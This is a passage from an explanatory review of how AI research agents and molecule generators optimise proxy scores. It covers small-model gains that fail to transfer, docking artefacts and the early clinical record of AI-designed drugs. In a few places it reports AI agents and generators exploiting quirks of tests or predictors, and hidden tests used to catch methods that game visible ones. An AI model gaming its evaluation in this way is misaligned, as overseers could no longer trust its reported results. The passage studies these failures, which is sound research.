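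They trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on one problem at a time, with 512 attempts in each of 50 steps. On one GPU programming task, its best program ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. On an older chip, the times were 2,198 and 4,531 microseconds. The model also improved the best known bound for a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős and beat the previous best score for removing noise from measurements of single cells. Training cost a few hundred dollars per problem. The method also builds on its earlier solutions, so the new objective may not explain all of the improvement.

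Maximizing a score is safest when the score is close to the final outcome. The running time of a GPU program is what the engineer wants to reduce, and a mathematical bound is true however the model found it. When the score is only an intermediate signal, maximizing it will also select for its largest errors. Maximizing the score can also reduce variety. *CURIO* (2026) notes that a large β may discourage exploration of promising ideas that still score badly, and adds a reward for results that are hard for the model to predict.

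Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, obtained a better result by training on many problems. They used AI agents to turn 1,000 machine-learning papers into small research tasks. In each task, a new method has to beat the paper's method, which the agents have reproduced. A score of 0 means the new method performs as well as the paper's, and a score of 100 means it improves on the paper's by the average size of the change, for better or worse, that a reference group of leading models produced.

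The team trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, first to imitate 1,000 examples from earlier research attempts and then on the measured results of 1,500 ideas. To test the training, the team gave the model's ideas for ten unseen papers to a much stronger model, GPT 5.6 Sol, which wrote the code and ran the experiments. The median score rose from 41 before training to 84 after imitation and 106 after training on results. Two-thirds of the gain came before the model received any experimental reward, and ten papers are too few to measure the remaining third precisely.

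Even so, the median idea improved on problems the model hadn't trained on, which a rising average on a single task can't show. The median doesn't show whether the best ideas improved too. The experiment differed from the earlier one in several ways, including the variety of problems, the initial imitation and the limits on how far training could move the model. Leading models had also carried out the ideas it learned from, which may have reduced the penalty for complexity. If so, better coding models will gradually remove this source of failure C.

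The scores in *Scientist World* are still intermediate signals, because the agents shrank the original experiments to save computing time. The median task took 0.4 hours on one GPU to construct. Each task keeps part of its evaluation hidden, which helps detect methods that exploit the visible tests, but a hidden test on a small model can't show how a method will perform on a large one.

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) proposes to save even more time by replacing experiments during training with a model's predictions of their results. The prediction is a surrogate for a small experiment, which is a surrogate for the large one. König and colleagues point out that a similar shortcut, estimating a model's benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark, fails for the best models. Predictions of experimental results could also fail for the most original ideas, which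 are the ones a research system most needs to recognise.

### Do small-scale gains survive in larger models?

Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas work on larger models or other data, a limitation they acknowledge. The gains could therefore be specific to the small test (failure A), or real but less important once other limits dominate (failure B). The running average of parameters may be a case of failure A. Like a falling learning rate, it steadies the parameters, so it may add little at the end of a long run, when the learning rate is already very low, though only a larger run could confirm this.

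Research on optimisers shows that the diagnosis can be hard even with larger runs. Wen and colleagues found that the best new optimisers had lost most of their advantage over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the new optimiser Muon no longer improved the average score on ordinary benchmarks (67.0%, against 67.2% for AdamW). Extending the trend to 7 billion parameters, the team predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW.

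Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, think some optimisers probably lose their advantage in larger models because their settings are scaled wrongly. The learning rate and other settings have to change as the model grows, and the right rule differs between optimisers. Muon and two similar optimisers kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the researchers used rules they had derived for each one, but quickly lost it with the wrong rules.

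Small errors matter because loss falls slowly as computing power increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computing power, as much as the whole advantage in dispute. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest model from smaller runs, rather than simply copying the small models' settings. When they checked the prediction with AdamW, the loss was very close to the best they could find, but the prediction may have been less accurate for Muon. The two teams also used different training text, so the disagreement isn't settled, and neither tested models anywhere near the size of the largest commercial ones.

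The dispute matters for a hypothesis generator because the same idea can pass or fail depending on what engineers carry over from the small test. If they copy the optimiser and the settings that did best in that test, the gain may vanish and look like failure B. If they also have a good rule for adjusting the settings, the gain may survive. Rewarding the generator for results on one small model favours settings that suit that model and doesn't train the generator to find such a rule.

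*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI research agent that tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters, then moved to one with 22 million and a harder set of images. The agent mistakenly kept its old settings until a person prompted it to check them again. Mixup, a technique that trains the model on blends of two images, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the first phase but raised it by 0.77 points in the second. Because the images changed along with the model, size alone may not explain the reversal.

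Other small-scale gains have carried over. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. It found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster, according to Fortune (2026). But the larger model was still fairly small. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) tries to train an agent, using reinforcement learning, to extrapolate from experiments that need little compute to ones that need much more. Examples of the agent's reasoning suggest that it learned general principles instead of memorising settings, but there are too few to show how reliable those principles are.

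Two projects at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, produced opposite results. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. The copies' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, two kinds of task they had not used to develop it.

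When the company tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggests that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they work with, which would be closest to failure A. But the company tested only one method and scored it simply, so the result could also reflect failure B or a test too crude to detect a modest gain. The agents also settled on similar ideas unless each started from a different point, so variety can shrink even without training on the reward. In this case, a vague suggestion at the start was enough to help.

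In August 2026 Anthropic reported better transfer from training methods that Claude agents developed to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence against failure A in its simplest form, where a method improves only the test developers used to choose it. It is weaker evidence about failure B, because commercial models are far more than 4.7 times the size of small research models.

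The company also had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The results didn't have to transfer from another model, because the agent ran its experiments on the model it was trying to improve. It could do so because the winning method needed only about 2,000 training examples. Testing pre-training ideas this way would be impractical, since every test would require another full training run.

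## Molecule generators rewarded on predicted binding

A molecule generator is a hypothesis generator that proposes chemical structures. Most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, the target, and changing what it does. Developers therefore often reward the generator according to a computer's estimate of how tightly each molecule would bind to the target. A laboratory can make the highest-scoring molecules and measure their binding, and years later a trial may show whether one of them helps patients. The computed score is a surrogate for laboratory binding, which is itself a surrogate for benefit to patients.

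### How a computer scores binding

A docking program, such as AutoDock Vina, starts with the three-dimensional structure of a protein and a pocket on its surface. It tries a molecule in many positions inside the pocket, estimates the energy of each, and reports the best estimate as a score. A more negative score means tighter predicted binding. The estimate is rough. According to *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations*, docking scores often leave out entropy (roughly, the freedom of movement lost when the molecule binds), and some programs ignore the surrounding water.

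Learned predictors rely on past measurements instead. Boltz-2 takes the protein's sequence and the molecule's structure, predicts how the two fit together, and estimates both the probability that they bind and the strength of the binding. Rajaonson, Lee and colleagues prefer the probability in *On the Selectivity of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (2026), because earlier work found that the strength estimates agreed less well with experiments.

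Either kind of score can serve as a reward. Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *PMO-Dock*, describe Saturn, a language model that writes molecules as strings of characters and learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{docking score}}{20} \times \text{drug-likeness} \times \frac{10 - \text{difficulty}}{9}$$

The docking score is treated here as a positive number. Drug-likeness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a molecule's properties resemble those of existing drugs. Difficulty runs from 1 for a molecule that is easy to make to 10 for one that is very hard. A molecule with a docking score of 10, a drug-likeness of 0.8 and a difficulty of 2.8 earns a reward of 0.32. Raising its docking score to 12 while cutting its drug-likeness to 0.6 would lower the reward to 0.29.

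*A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026) describes a generator that learns from Boltz-2's predictions in the same way. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) replaces an expensive laboratory test with a learned predictor and treats its predictions as the truth, but warns that optimisation can exploit the predictor's errors.

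### Heavy, greasy molecules

Docking scores favour heavy, greasy molecules because each extra atom can add contacts with the protein. *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) notes that such molecules often behave badly in the body and bind to other proteins. A generator can therefore raise its score by adding greasy atoms even if the molecule becomes no better as a drug, which is failure A.

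*Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a test in which researchers rewarded the molecule generator Saturn on the docking score alone. Saturn needed only 10,000 scored molecules to match the best scores that four other methods had reached with 400,000, but its top molecules were greasy and, in the researchers' judgment, unreasonable.

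One remedy is to divide the docking score by the number of non-hydrogen atoms. A molecule with 20 such atoms and a score of −8 gets −0.40 per atom, while one with 40 atoms and a score of −11 gets a weaker −0.28. The terms for drug-likeness and difficulty of synthesis in Saturn's full reward also help. Simonyan and colleagues inspected molecules from four generators that worked under such limits and found no strange structures. This is good evidence that the generators weren't exploiting the score in the crudest way, but a chemist can't tell whether a sensible molecule will bind just by looking at it.

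### Checks with a second scorer

Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, looked for subtler exploitation. They took lists of molecules that laboratories had recorded as active or inactive against a protein and split each list in half. They trained the predictor that supplied the reward on one half, and a control predictor of the same type on the other. They trained a third predictor on the same half as the first, but with a different random seed. Each predictor was a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active.

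Three generators then optimised molecules for each of three proteins. The reward score rose, but the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one predictor and its data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but disputed its cause. They kept a tenth of each list out of training and found that the predictors gave different scores to those molecules and their close chemical relatives even before any optimisation. For the protein EGFR, molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the reward predictor scored below 0.2 on the control. A generator that found more molecules like these would produce the same gap. The lists were also small, with 667 to 842 molecules each and as few as 40 active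 ones, so predictors trained on different halves of a list could easily differ.

Langevin and colleagues then set up two tasks in which the predictors agreed beforehand, and started the generators from molecules similar to the training data. The gap almost disappeared. This is convincing evidence for their explanation that much of the original gap was there from the start and that selection for high scores exposed it (the regressional form of Goodhart's law). They accept that generators may still exploit errors in other settings. Even when the predictors agreed, one generator produced chemically implausible molecules, including long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds. Predictors trained on similar data can share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that a molecule is good.

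For a developer, the damage is similar whichever explanation is right, because the search puts its effort into molecules that only one predictor scores highly. In *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026), for example, researchers designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind PD-L1, starting from six frameworks. One search method put 53% of its effort into a framework that scored highly on the predictor used as the reward. None of the resulting designs passed a second predictor, which placed the nanobody differently on its target. But neither predictor is a laboratory test, so the second one could be wrong.

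A second scorer can also give partial reassurance. In *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026), two generators each used 1,000 Vina scores to improve molecules already known to bind the protein SETDB1. HELiX, the generator with the better Vina scores, also scored better on GNINA, an independently trained scorer. But within each generator's molecules, the rank correlation between the two scorers was below 0.3, so using GNINA instead of Vina to select molecules to make would have led to quite different choices.

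Sometimes laboratory data show the error directly. *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026) describes SABLE, a system that modifies a starting molecule to improve its Boltz-2 score. SABLE improved the score for all four proteins tested. But for one protein, Boltz-2 had rated the starting molecule as much more active than experiments had found, so a further gain in the score meant little.

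### Rare errors in libraries of billions

Chemical suppliers now list billions of molecules they could make on request, and researchers use computer docking to decide which to buy. Such a screen shows the effect of selection alone, because no generator learns from the docking scores.

Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* that docking scores improved steadily as libraries grew, but the very best scores improved suspiciously fast. Many of the top molecules were artefacts that scored well because of gaps in the scoring method. When the team docked 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 were modelled with the wrong arrangement of hydrogen atoms and bonds.

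As a library grows, rare artefacts crowd good molecules out of the top-scoring list, much like the rare software bug in the earlier worked example. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact with an extremely good score, a library of a million contains 10 of them, which would take up a tenth of a top-100 list. A library of a billion contains 10,000, more than enough to fill the list.

*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested a second scorer as a filter. According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), the researchers rescored 128 molecules that had very high docking scores against AmpC, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics, using a method that treats water differently. They then had all 128 made and tested.

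| Verdict of the second scorer | Molecules | Inhibited AmpC in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Probable artefact | 39 | 0 |
| No objection | 89 | 51 (57%) |

The filter would have raised the share of active molecules from 40% to 57%. It would still have let through about half of the inactive molecules, which made up 38 of the 89 it accepted. The choice of second scorer also matters, because another method caught at most 24 artefacts and wrongly flagged 9 real inhibitors. In earlier data on nine other proteins, the successful filter had flagged a potent molecule in three cases, so a second scorer can add false negatives.

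A cheaper precaution is to buy some lower-ranked molecules as well as the top-ranked ones. Lyu and colleagues simulated choosing 20 molecules from each of five bands, from the top 100 down to the top million. In large libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

### Hit rates in the laboratory

In computer benchmarks, a "hit" is usually a molecule with a good enough score. Saturn had a 56% hit rate on two proteins that Simonyan and colleagues had kept out of its tuning, but nobody made the molecules. Laboratory tests of docking screens provide better evidence about the score, although screening is an easier test of it than generation because a screen can only select molecules from a catalogue.

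The AmpC screens are encouraging. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports a screen of 1.7 billion molecules, of which the team tested 1,521. The hit rate was twice that of an earlier screen of 99 million, and the inhibitors were more potent. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (2026), Mailhot, Holland and colleagues searched 13.2 billion molecules and tested 241. Of those tested, 106 (44%) inhibited the enzyme at least weakly, and 24 of the 106 had an inhibition constant below 10 micromolar (a lower constant means a stronger inhibitor).

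Mailhot and colleagues put the hit rates of the three screens, from smallest to largest, at 2%, 25% and 37%. The jump from 2% to 25% is much bigger than the twofold rise in the 2025 paper, but hit rates depend on how weak an inhibitor can be and still count as a hit, and the smallest screen had tested only 44 molecules. The comparison between the two larger screens is firmer. Among 187 molecules from each, the screen of 13.2 billion molecules produced 27 inhibitors stronger than 13 micromolar and the screen of 1.7 billion produced 11.

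Docking can work well despite its artefacts, at least on the enzyme AmpC. The researchers knew this enzyme unusually well, chose from roughly the top-scoring 1 in 250,000 molecules instead of only the very highest scorers, and inspected candidates by eye. A generator that automatically maximises the score has none of these safeguards unless its developers add them.

The same experiments show failure C. The strongest inhibitor in the 1.7-billion screen, at 460 nanomolar, ranked only 391st by docking score among the tested molecules. A team that tested only the top 187 would have missed it, and the best inhibitor they found would have been about half as strong. A fixed cut-off can also miss active molecules. *ConfHit* (2026) uses a common threshold for a Vina hit that captures about 75% of molecules known to be active and rejects the rest. Docking scores for the same molecule can also vary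 by chance from run to run. Simonyan and colleagues partly averaged out this variation by using three runs for their hardest tasks.

A molecule can bind to its target in the laboratory without doing anything useful. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares screens of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules against a receptor that a drug may need to switch on or off. The hits from the smaller library bound to the receptor, but none measurably switched it on or off. The larger library yielded some molecules that switched it on and others that switched it off, at low concentrations. The team tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

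### One protein among many

Even a perfect binding score for one protein doesn't account for the disease's other causes (failure B). The amyloid antibodies bind their target and clear most of the plaque, but tighter binding would not have stopped tau or vascular damage. Developers can search for molecules that act on two proteins, and *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* reports one that binds both the adenosine A2A and dopamine D2 receptors. But developers can't use the scores to determine which two proteins matter in a disease.

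Failure D arises when a molecule also binds proteins it shouldn't. Drugs against the cancer target PARP1, for example, can harm blood cells if they also block the closely related PARP2. Rajaonson and colleagues tested nine generators against a panel of 22 protein structures linked to serious side effects. They checked whether each molecule's docking score was clearly better for its target than for each structure in the panel, after adjusting for the tendency of some pockets to give almost every molecule a better score. For several targets, molecules passed more than half of the individual comparisons, but almost none passed all 22.

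Passing every comparison is much harder than passing most of them. If a molecule had an independent 80% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all 22 would be

$$0.8^{22} \approx 0.7\%$$

The requirement may be stricter than medicine needs, since more than half of approved small-molecule drugs interact with over five proteins. The test also relies on docking scores, which are error-prone. Still, two generators designed for selectivity had no consistent advantage when the target and the other protein were similar. A reward can penalise binding to a named protein, as Saturn's does in some tasks, but not an interaction that its designers didn't think to score.

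A drug can also cause harm by binding to its intended target in healthy tissue. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs with computer models, halted its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. The deaths alone don't show whether the drug caused harm by binding to its target or to another protein. If it was the target, a drug with a better binding score could have been more dangerous.

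### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small group of people, and phase 2 trials give the first real indication of whether a drug works in patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis from the Boston Consulting Group, is the best-known count of AI-discovered drugs. The most recent comparison is from the health-data company IQVIA, which Roland (2026) describes in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives figures from the financial-data company PitchBook.

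| Compiled by | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group | 80–90% | About 40% | Phase 1 well above the historical average, phase 2 similar to it |
| PitchBook | About 80–90% | 40% | Industry averages of 40–65% and 29% |
| IQVIA | 75% | Level with peers | Similar small companies' programmes without AI |

The first two rows have nearly identical figures and may rest on many of the same trials, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations. The strength of the evidence also depends on which average is the right comparison. ProMarket puts the Boston Consulting Group's sample at about two dozen molecules. If 19 of 24 passed phase 1, a result at least that good would occur by chance in about one in 300 samples at a true rate of 50%, but in about one in ten at 65%.

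The phase 2 success rate is even less certain, because AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials, according to PitchBook. If four of ten phase 2 trials succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%, so AI-designed drugs could succeed much more often than others or much less often. IQVIA checked each programme's use of AI instead of relying on companies' own descriptions, but its sample is also fairly small.

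No source reports enough phase 3 trials of AI-discovered drugs, the large studies that usually precede approval, to compare success rates. According to a 2025 paper cited by IntuitionLabs, no AI-discovered drug had yet completed phase 3. The paper was about rentosertib, a drug from the AI company Insilico. IntuitionLabs also reports that Insilico had registered a phase 3 trial of the drug by mid-2026.

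### Why phase 1 might improve more than phase 2

These results are consistent with AI improving early signals faster than efficacy, but they don't show that the early signals are misleading. Suppose 50 of 100 ordinary drugs and 85 of 100 AI-designed drugs pass phase 1, and 40% of each group then succeed in phase 2. That leaves 20 ordinary drugs and 34 AI-designed ones. If the 35 additional AI-designed drugs had all been useless, only 20 of the 85 would have succeeded in phase 2, a rate of 24%. Roland similarly argues from IQVIA's data that if AI merely helped weak drugs through phase 1, a larger share should fail in phase 2. The argument is sound, but with so few trials, a real fall in the success rate could have gone unnoticed.

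A more ordinary explanation is that the two phases test different things. Better chemistry can make a drug safer and easier to absorb, which helps in phase 1. Phase 2 also depends on whether acting on the target changes the disease. In IQVIA's sample, the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that researchers already knew. If phase 2 failures usually come from choosing the wrong target, these programmes should have phase 2 results similar to everyone else's. The binding score would then have predicted binding correctly, and the error would be in assuming that acting on the target would treat the disease. CETP inhibitors failed in a similar way when they raised HDL cholesterol without preventing heart attacks.

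The companies' choices could also account for part of the phase 1 advantage. Drugs for well-studied targets may be safer regardless of who designs them. A small company with one main drug may be more willing than a large one to continue after a mediocre phase 1 result. Companies also stop developing some drugs for lack of money. The counts also don't separate generators rewarded on predicted binding from other uses of AI, such as choosing which patients to treat.

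Comparing AI-designed drugs with conventional drugs for the same targets would remove one of these uncertainties. If the AI-designed drugs passed phase 1 more often and did equally well in phase 2, the choice of target would be the more likely obstacle. If they did worse in phase 2, developers would have reason to suspect the scores used to select them.
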